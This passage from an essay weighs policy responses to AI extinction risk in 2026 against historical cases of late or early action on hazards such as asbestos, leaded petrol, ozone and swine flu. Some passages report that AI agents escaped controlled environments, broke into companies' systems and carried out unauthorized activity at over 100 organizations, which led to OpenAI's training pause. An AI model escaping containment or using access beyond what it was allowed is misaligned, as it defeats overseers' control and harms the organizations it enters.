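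| Measure | Enforceable? | Position in December 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | In force | Managing severe risks, including loss of control |
| California and New York laws | Yes | California's in force, New York's due in 2027 | Disclosure of catastrophic risks and incidents |
| US limits on China's access to chips | Yes | Tightened in November | Keeping a lead over China |
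| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | If passed | Introduced, not passed | Preventing extinction and loss of control |
| White House accord | No | First deadlines on 31 December | Audits and control of unsafe models |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | Agreed, few details published | Avoiding accidents and misunderstandings |
| OpenAI's training pause | No | Ended on 1 October | Stopping models from escaping tests |

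The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers cover part of the danger Tegmark describes, but they mainly govern models offered in Europe and do not forbid anyone to build a superintelligence.

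California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control over their systems, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws could give the public and other governments earlier warning, but a company that disclosed a frightening risk could usually continue its work.

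The bill that Sanders introduced in September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar is the only proposal in the table that would prohibit superintelligence. It would also stop the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules and begun to review models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means being forced to dissolve (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Outside the United States, the bill relies on treaties, allies and export controls.

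Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times gave it little chance of passing a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders earlier that month to speed up other bills on AI oversight, because AI agents had escaped from controlled environments.

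The November elections somewhat improved the bill's prospects. Common Dreams quotes Sanders calling on "the new Democratic majority" to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, and Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" to act. The sponsors will still have to reintroduce the bill, because unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027. President Trump, who has opposed stricter oversight, could also veto it.

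### Voluntary measures

Trump has preferred agreements that companies can leave. In June 2026 he set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, and on 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the companies agree to monitor their models, both in training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to prevent the models from getting into other computer systems. An internal team and an outside auditor are supposed to check that these measures work.

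The accord's title is misleading because, on the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications wherever the law allows. The accord therefore covers ordinary AI models and does not limit how capable they may become. Some of its terms are still relevant to extinction risk, because a model that gets into other systems without permission has taken one of the steps researchers fear.

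There has been slight progress since the accord was signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the six companies set deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will monitor whether models stay aligned. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The accord has no penalties, so it depends on companies keeping promises that may cost them money.

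Diplomacy with China has also advanced, though not towards a pause. In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House, following Trump's vocabulary, calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them an "AI Dialogue". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could eventually help with verification, but neither government has said it would use them to enforce a limit.

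Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That could reduce the danger of an accidental war, which might itself be catastrophic, but it would not stop a laboratory from losing control of a superintelligence built for civilian research. Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the summit as friendly but without a major breakthrough.

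Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Such rules could slow Chinese development and give American companies more room to be careful, but they make trust harder to build. On the day he met Xi, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

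### What companies have given up

OpenAI's training pause is the clearest case of a company stopping work because of something its own model did. After the September escape, the company stopped training its most capable models, repaired its systems and blocked internet access, then resumed training on 1 October after 11 days. The pause was a sacrifice in a fast race, but it was far shorter than the six months the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2023. OpenAI used the time to strengthen containment rather than to solve alignment. It has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which suggests the problem was much wider than one mistake. Meta has also delayed its Muse model for months over safety.

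Sanders's office complained in September that companies had said they would stop if AI became too dangerous but had taken no "meaningful steps" to do so. That was too harsh on OpenAI, whose pause had just begun, but fairer as a criticism of the industry's long-term promises. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The payoff table shows why a company might make this change even if it believed the danger was real. At a 15 percent risk, a state that pauses while its rival races gets a lower payoff than if both had raced. If Anthropic reasons the same way, it will pause only when it is far ahead or when its competitors pause too.

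### Whether "ignored" is the right word

Governments have written laws about severe AI risks, two presidents who distrust each other have discussed human control, and a leading company has interrupted its most important work, so the warnings have not been ignored. This attention began before 2026. Roussel and colleagues list President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers share safety test results with the government, and a British summit the next month at which 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks. They take such events as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. However, Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his later process for sharing models with the government is voluntary, so government action has not grown steadily as the warnings have.

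A better criticism is that the response is much weaker than the claimed danger would justify. Much of what has been done concerns disclosure, cybersecurity, military accidents or competition with China. The European and state laws, the accord and OpenAI's pause address loss of control, but none of them would stop a company that followed the procedures from building a superintelligence nobody knew how to align. The one proposal that would prevent this has not passed. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10 percent, this is serious neglect. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent could reasonably oppose a ban and still want stricter audits than companies now face.

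The reason for the weak response also matters. Trump told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president could say this because he was indifferent to the danger, or because he believed China would keep developing AI regardless.

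## Dangers that were acted on late

Supporters of the comparison can also point to real cases of slow responses to true warnings. Governments were slow to act on asbestos, leaded petrol, smoking and climate change, and they lost important weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of the obstacles that delayed action in these cases also exist for AI.

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published a volume of case histories of hazards that were acted on late, and in 2013 it published a second, *Late lessons from early warnings*. It asked contributors the same seven questions about each case and had the chapters peer reviewed. Most of the past hazards it chose had proved real, so the collection can help explain delay, but we can't use it to estimate how often alarming warnings are true.

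The table gives the main dates for five dangers. "Strong evidence" means convincing evidence of the main harm, and "serious action" means a measure that limited the danger in practice. These dates are matters of judgment, and a historian could move some of them by a decade or more.

| Danger | First credible warning | Strong evidence | First serious action | Lag after warning | Lag after strong evidence |
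|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1930 | 1969 | 71 years | 39 years |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1922 | 1979 | 1976 | 54 years | None (action came 3 years earlier) |
| Smoking (United States) | 1950 | 1964 | 1971 | 21 years | 7 years |
| Climate change (worldwide) | 1965 | 1995 | 2005 | 40 years | 10 years |
| COVID-19 (Britain) | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 23 March 2020 | 12 weeks | 7.5 weeks |

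### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, brake linings and many other products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that its dust was injuring workers' lungs. The particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Nobody refuted her report, according to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, but officials ignored it.

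A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man of 33 with diseased lungs. The man said that ten people had been working in his part of the factory when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories were now said to be trying to keep the dust down. The inquiry did not recognize asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada, who would have had to pay if they misjudged the risk, were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

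The British government finally commissioned a proper study, which appeared in 1930. Of 363 asbestos workers, about a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The disease affected 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more and none of those who had worked with it for less than four. These figures were probably too low, because the study left out people who had become too ill to work. The government introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process and led to only two prosecutions by 1968. The table therefore lists the tighter rules of 1969 as the first serious action.

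Researchers linked asbestos to cancer decades before Britain's ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the normal risk of lung cancer among long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale, and the company's directors tried to suppress his results. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 47 patients with mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer, and found that 45 had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps.

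Part of the delay came from real uncertainty. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, so the illnesses doctors saw were caused by the dustier factories of the past. A company could say that its present factories were safe, and nobody could prove otherwise for another 20 years. By then the company would have reduced the dust again and could repeat the claim. Gee and Greenberg describe another false reassurance from the 1980s, when workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party, a group that excluded the workers asbestos had killed.

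Some American oil refineries were using mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s, but asbestos stayed in use partly because it was cheap. Its price did not include the cost of the illnesses it caused. Around 2000, researchers expected asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the next 35 years. A study for Greenpeace estimated that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims than the 52,600 expected if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

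### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead prevented engine "knock", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1922 another chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

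This account comes mainly from *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in the 2013 volume. Herbert Needleman's research later helped discredit leaded petrol, and the industry attacked him for it, so he is not a neutral historian. However, much of the chapter rests on letters and official records from the time.

In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant making the additive for leaded petrol died within days of each other after suffering hallucinations and paranoia. Another 35 showed severe symptoms of lead poisoning. New York State banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General then called a conference in Washington for May 1925. It was supposed to last several days and consider alternatives, but it ended in less than seven hours without discussing any.

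In the morning, industry representatives argued that leaded petrol was essential to American progress, that every innovation has risks, that the dead workers had been careless, and that drivers and pedestrians were in no danger. In the afternoon, public health experts replied that the companies should have to show that the product was safe. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, thought 27 months of sales without any known poisoning of the public were enough to call leaded petrol safe. He was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive. A week earlier he had written privately that he could agree with a colleague who wanted to end public use of the additive, but feared that progress could not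 go on under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations".

Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. His question put the burden of proof back on the doctors. When nobody has good data, people go on using a product if critics have to prove it harmful, whereas it would stay off the market during research if the company had to prove it safe. For a poison that builds up slowly, the difference can be several decades of exposure.

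The company suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. Over seven months, the committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if the government regulated it properly. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to continue the research. The government never did, and for the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive. According to Kovarik's *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (2005), 90 percent of American petrol between 1930 and 1976 contained lead.

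For most of this period, the industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, mistook people who had been exposed to lead for an unexposed comparison group. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant who did not, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. When critics pointed out that everyone at the plant might be breathing lead fumes, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, as well as in their food and utensils. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Kehoe had still not found an unexposed group. Patterson examined old ice from Greenland and ancient mummies, and worked out that modern people had at least a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as people had before industry. He later lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service.

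The industry also had less reason to defend lead by then. General Motors had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that new cars would have catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins these converters. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead, and manufacturers challenged the order in court, arguing that lead in the air had poisoned nobody. In 1976 an appeal court upheld the order, ruling that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm", the reverse of the rule that had prevailed in 1925.

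Strong evidence of harm to ordinary children came three years later. Needleman measured the lead in milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and found that children with more lead had IQs about five points lower on average. The industry called this difference small, but if IQ scores average 100 and follow the usual bell curve, a five-point drop in the average raises the share of children scoring below 70 from about 2.3 percent to 4.8 percent. The EPA had therefore acted before the best evidence was available, and most of the delay came from the decades when no independent researchers were looking for that evidence.

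The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Other countries took longer, and 117 were still using leaded petrol in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for road vehicles, in July 2021, 99 years after the first warning. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) led the campaign against leaded petrol, and its *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

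Mixing alcohol into petrol could also prevent knock. In 1921 Midgley drove a car fuelled by petrol mixed with 30 percent alcohol to an engineers' meeting and praised the fuel, although it was expensive. By 1925 his employer had invested in lead, and he and his boss were telling the public that no alternative existed.

### Tobacco, climate change and manufactured doubt

Tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous and also deliberately kept the question open. In 1950 studies in Britain and the United States found that people with lung cancer were far more likely to have smoked than other patients. In January 1954 the American companies published a full-page statement in hundreds of newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to pay for more research. Brown & Williamson, a tobacco company, described the approach in a 1969 internal memo with the words "Doubt is our product".

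This tactic is called manufactured doubt. A company that uses it only has to persuade people that scientists still disagree, not that its product is safe. It can do this by funding research into other causes of the harm or by demanding a standard of proof that no study can meet. The company can keep selling as long as governments wait for scientists to agree. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 1971 a law banned cigarette advertisements from American television and radio. The Surgeon General's office later estimated that smoking killed about 20 million Americans between 1964 and 2014.

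Oil companies have faced similar accusations about climate change. In a 1965 report, scientists warned President Johnson that carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels could cause marked changes in climate. This was their first explicit warning to an American president about fossil fuels, according to Knowable Magazine. In 1979 another panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 3°C, according to the history blog All Our Yesterdays. Oreskes writes in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* that by 1995 the UN's climate panel had found strong evidence that humans were already affecting the climate. The first binding limits on emissions took effect in 2005 under the Kyoto Protocol. They covered only some rich countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

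Exxon's scientists were making forecasts during much of this time. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran, mostly with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

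Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, and called it accurate if known uncertainties could explain the difference between predicted and actual warming. Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 percent, were accurate. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of one forecast, and when they counted each graph or table only once, ten of 12, or 83 percent, were accurate. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent scientists were predicting. The earliest projection, from 1977, was too high.

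Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no warming. In simplified form,

skill = 1 − (error of the projection) / (error of predicting no warming)

If a model predicts 0.25°C of warming in a decade and the Earth warms by 0.20°C, the model is off by 0.05°C. A forecast of no change would be off by 0.20°C. The model's error is a quarter as large, so its skill is 75 percent. The 16 projections had an average skill of 67 percent. The well-known forecasts that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

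In public the company emphasized uncertainty. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". The company's own scientists had by then been making such predictions for about two decades. Replying to an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes, ExxonMobil called it the work of activists and said its statements had always been consistent with its understanding of the science. Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to be careful with their account of the company's motives, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

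It is harder to say how much of the delay Exxon caused. Its forecasts were no better than those governments could get from their own scientists, and five of the 12 documents were published papers. Replacing fossil fuels was also very expensive in the 1980s, and each country gained by letting others pay for it. Doubt gave people who already preferred to wait a respectable reason to do so. The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050.

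### The first weeks of COVID-19

The delay over COVID-19 was much shorter, and the doubt arose without anyone deliberately creating it. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the disease spread between people, and the organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Britain went into lockdown on 23 March.

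At first nobody knew how deadly the virus was or how often people without symptoms passed it on. By February much of this was clearer, but Britain had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread. Ministers and advisers also worried about the cost of a lockdown and about how long people would put up with it. The World Health Organization could warn countries but could not order them to act.

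By March 2020, Covid infections were doubling about every three or four days, so they could roughly quadruple in a week. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020, nearly half of the first wave's total. That figure comes from a model and depends on what people would have done without an order, but it shows how much harm a short delay can do when a danger grows exponentially.

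### Which causes of delay apply to AI

The closest parallel between lead and AI is the burden of proof. In most countries, a company may train a more powerful model without first showing that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition would reverse this rule for superintelligence. Opponents of AI restrictions use some of the arguments the lead industry used in 1925, and Hayhurst's fear about surviving among the nations sounds much like current fears about China.

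The wording of a question can shift the burden of proof. In the 1980s the British government asked a scientific panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm. The panel's first report, in 1984, was inconclusive. If the government had asked for the lowest level of lead at which any harm could be detected, it would probably have received a more worrying answer. In 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* was similarly reassuring about whether deployed systems could take control of humanity. A government could also ask developers to show that their next system will be unable to do so, which would be much harder.

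The doctors in 1925, however, were asking for a long study, which scientists knew how to do. Nobody knows what test would prove that a superintelligence is safe, so a demand for proof could become a permanent ban. Someone might think the doctors were right and still consider this demand unreasonable.

Uncertainty is also a greater problem for AI than it was for asbestos. A study of 363 workers could show that asbestos dust was dangerous, but nobody has yet lived with a superintelligence, so there is no similar group to study. Asbestos companies could argue that conditions were improving, since their newer factories were less dusty than the ones that had made people ill. AI developers can't offer the same reassurance, because each new model is usually more capable than the ones already tested.

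AI companies control much of the relevant research, as the lead industry did. But outside groups such as METR can investigate some AI systems and publish criticisms, although Anthropic kept important data out of METR's published report. For decades, nobody outside the lead industry did comparable work on leaded petrol.

Manufactured doubt has the weakest counterpart in AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development, whereas tobacco companies did not ask one another to slow down over the risk that cigarettes were deadly. Parts of the AI industry spend heavily to prevent regulation, but that is different from hiding what they know. Researchers such as LeCun sincerely think the danger is overstated, even though their doubts are convenient for investors. The accusation of manufacturing doubt would be much stronger if internal documents showed that a company privately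 expected a catastrophe while publicly denying the risk. Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private would be a mild version of this, if true.

Substitutes are harder to find for AI. Mineral wool could replace asbestos for many uses, and other fuels could prevent engine knock without lead, but nothing else is expected to bring the same benefits as a superintelligence. As with climate change and COVID-19, no authority is in charge, because none can give orders to every country that might build one.

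Leaded petrol also became easier to ban when a powerful industry no longer wanted it. General Motors came to oppose lead because of catalytic converters, regardless of its views on children's health. No industry clearly plays this role for AI yet, though companies whose systems AI agents have broken into now have a financial reason to want stricter control.

### Whether late action would still help

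Lead, asbestos and tobacco were already harming people when the decisive studies appeared, so researchers could measure the harm, and late action was still worth taking. Children born after the phase-out had much less lead in their blood. A ban on asbestos cannot save people who have already inhaled enough to kill them, but it protects the next generation of workers. Britain's late lockdown still prevented further infections. In all these cases governments could learn from the damage and do better afterwards.

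Researchers who warn about AI are concerned about a catastrophe that might leave nobody to learn from it. Suppose an ordinary harm kills the same number of people every year for a century. A government that acts after 50 years still prevents half of the deaths. Now suppose there is no harm at first, but a 2 percent chance every year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If governments take 50 years to act, roughly the lag for leaded petrol, there is a 64 percent chance that the catastrophe will already have happened. If it has not, acting is still worthwhile, but the record up to then will not show how close the catastrophe came.

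This makes a long delay much more dangerous with AI than it was with asbestos, but it also removes the kind of evidence that eventually persuaded people about asbestos. A government must either wait for victims or act on arguments alone. The appeal court in 1976 had an easier choice, because lead was a known poison and researchers had already measured it in people's blood.

AI could still cause smaller disasters first, and governments could learn from those. The deaths at the New Jersey plant in 1924 made headlines and led New York to ban leaded petrol within weeks. They did not change national policy for long because the industry presented them as a danger to factory workers, not the public. Developers could similarly blame an AI disaster on a fault in one model or one company's security, and they might sometimes be right.

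The lag for AI also depends on which warning counts as the first credible one. Good described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, about sixty years before any government had enforceable rules about losing control of AI. But no machine of that time was remotely capable of it, and few people would have thought regulation sensible. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of the most powerful models a little over three years after the open letter of March 2023. That is quick compared with asbestos or lead, but it may still be too slow if Hubinger is right to give extinction more than a 10 percent chance within a decade.

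The 1925 committee's scientists approved leaded petrol on the understanding that the government would keep studying it. Nobody had a duty to do so, and the committee's request for more research went unheeded. The current voluntary White House accord likewise lets companies continue while they hire auditors and write safety standards, and does not require them to stop if they miss the deadlines.

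## Dangers acted on early, and false alarms

Many of the examples of long delays, such as those over asbestos and leaded petrol, come from a European Environment Agency collection whose editors were looking for delay. Only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action. In other cases, people acted within a few years of a warning or before anyone had been hurt. Some of these dangers were real, while others proved much smaller than feared or never arrived.

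### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy perhaps 100,000 ozone molecules, because it emerges from the reactions unchanged. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would lead to more skin cancer and crop damage.

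Before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in them. Manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants or to pumps. International action was slower. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate but did not require direct action, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*.

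Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole. In 1990, with the evidence much stronger, they changed the target to a complete phase-out.

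Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to its design. The treaty set binding schedules, with later dates for developing countries, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990, the parties added a fund to pay developing countries to adopt alternatives. China and India had been skeptical, but both joined soon after.

The treaty also became easier to agree on when DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, changed its position. In 1975 the company had promised to stop making them if scientists showed that they were a health hazard, but it then opposed regulation for years and put aside its research on substitutes. In 1986 it supported international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its motives were probably partly commercial. Substitutes for refrigeration cost more than CFCs and would sell only if governments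 restricted CFCs, and DuPont was better placed than most competitors to develop them. The substitutes were therefore partly a result of regulation, since companies had little reason to finish developing them without it.

Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the substances the treaty covers. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations estimated that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. The treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, a much shorter delay than for asbestos or leaded petrol, but the damage had already begun. The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) mentions the ozone layer and "mad cow" disease as cases from the agency's first volume of late lessons.

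### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked laboratories everywhere to stop such work with tumor viruses, as well as experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, the laboratories complied.

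The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from scientists who broke them.

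The feared bacteria never appeared. Within a few years most biologists thought the experiments were much safer than they had assumed, and the institutes began to relax the rules. James Watson, who had signed the request for a pause, came to regret it. The episode shows that scientists can voluntarily stop a promising line of research before there are any victims, though in this case the danger may have hardly existed.

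The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017. In 2023 it asked AI companies for a pause about as long as the one that Paul Berg's group of biologists had called for in 1974 on some genetic engineering experiments. The companies did not stop. Berg's group had asked for much less, because most biologists could carry on with other experiments and few companies had money at stake.

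### The Y2K fault

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the year as 1900. Programmers warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing their systems, and only scattered failures occurred when the date changed.

The fault was real. In Sheffield, an unrepaired program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. People disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or only many small failures that could have been fixed as they appeared.

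Skeptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared much less for Y2K than the United States and had little trouble. In an online discussion, one Astral Codex Ten reader recalled expecting serious damage because about half of small businesses had done nothing, and was still puzzled that so little went wrong. Another suggested that these businesses used standard software that the vendor had already fixed. Whole countries could have benefited from other people's repairs in the same way. If so, their lack of trouble doesn't show that the repairs were unnecessary.

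### Swine flu in 1976

The 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu is a clearer false alarm. In late January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed 40 to 50 million people.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, explain why experts took this so seriously. New strains often appeared at a low level late in one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next. Some researchers thought dangerous strains came back every sixty or seventy years, and nearly sixty had passed since 1918. Others believed in an eleven-year cycle because there had been epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, although that cycle put the next one in 1979. The 1957 epidemic also gave experts a reason to act quickly, since doctors had given only about a quarter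 of the available doses before the main outbreaks.

One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger became clearer. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues apparently rejected this during a break in the meeting, because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were ill. Experts who met President Ford voted unanimously for vaccination, and he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. He later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." In Britain, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms, but the American campaign went ahead.

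About 40 million of some 200 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and they suspended the campaign. The disease affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. These rates imply 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated, of which fewer than 40 would have been expected without the vaccine. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, and the vaccine can't be the reason, since few people outside the United States had received it.

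The decision may have been reasonable. Vaccination cost the federal and local governments about $125 million, and lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a similar loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 6 percent, or 12 percent if it could have prevented only half the loss. However, storing the vaccine might have preserved some of the benefit without injuring anyone. Hansen and Tickner also found signs that officials had not properly considered dissenting views.

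### The famine forecasts

In 1967 the brothers William and Paul Paddock published *Famine 1975!*, which advised the United States to stop sending food to countries it considered beyond saving, including India. A year later the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed people in that decade, for example in Bangladesh and Cambodia, but far fewer than he had predicted. The world's population has more than doubled since then, and food production has grown faster.

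New varieties of wheat and rice were one of the main reasons the forecast famines did not happen. But Ehrlich had ruled out such a rescue, and India had a record wheat harvest in the year his book appeared, which weakens the case that he described a real danger and plant breeders averted it. Fear of overpopulation also did serious harm. During India's state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, officials sterilized millions of people, many of them under pressure.

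The forecasters went wrong by projecting population growth forward while underestimating the growth in crop yields. A forecast about AI could fail in a similar way if it assumed that capabilities will keep advancing but alignment research will not.

### How many alarms are false

Swine flu is one of four genuine false alarms in Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 cases that other writers had described as unnecessary regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. The European Environment Agency published the review in its 2013 volume of late lessons. An earlier version appeared as a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The table totals their verdicts.

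| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no government regulated | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

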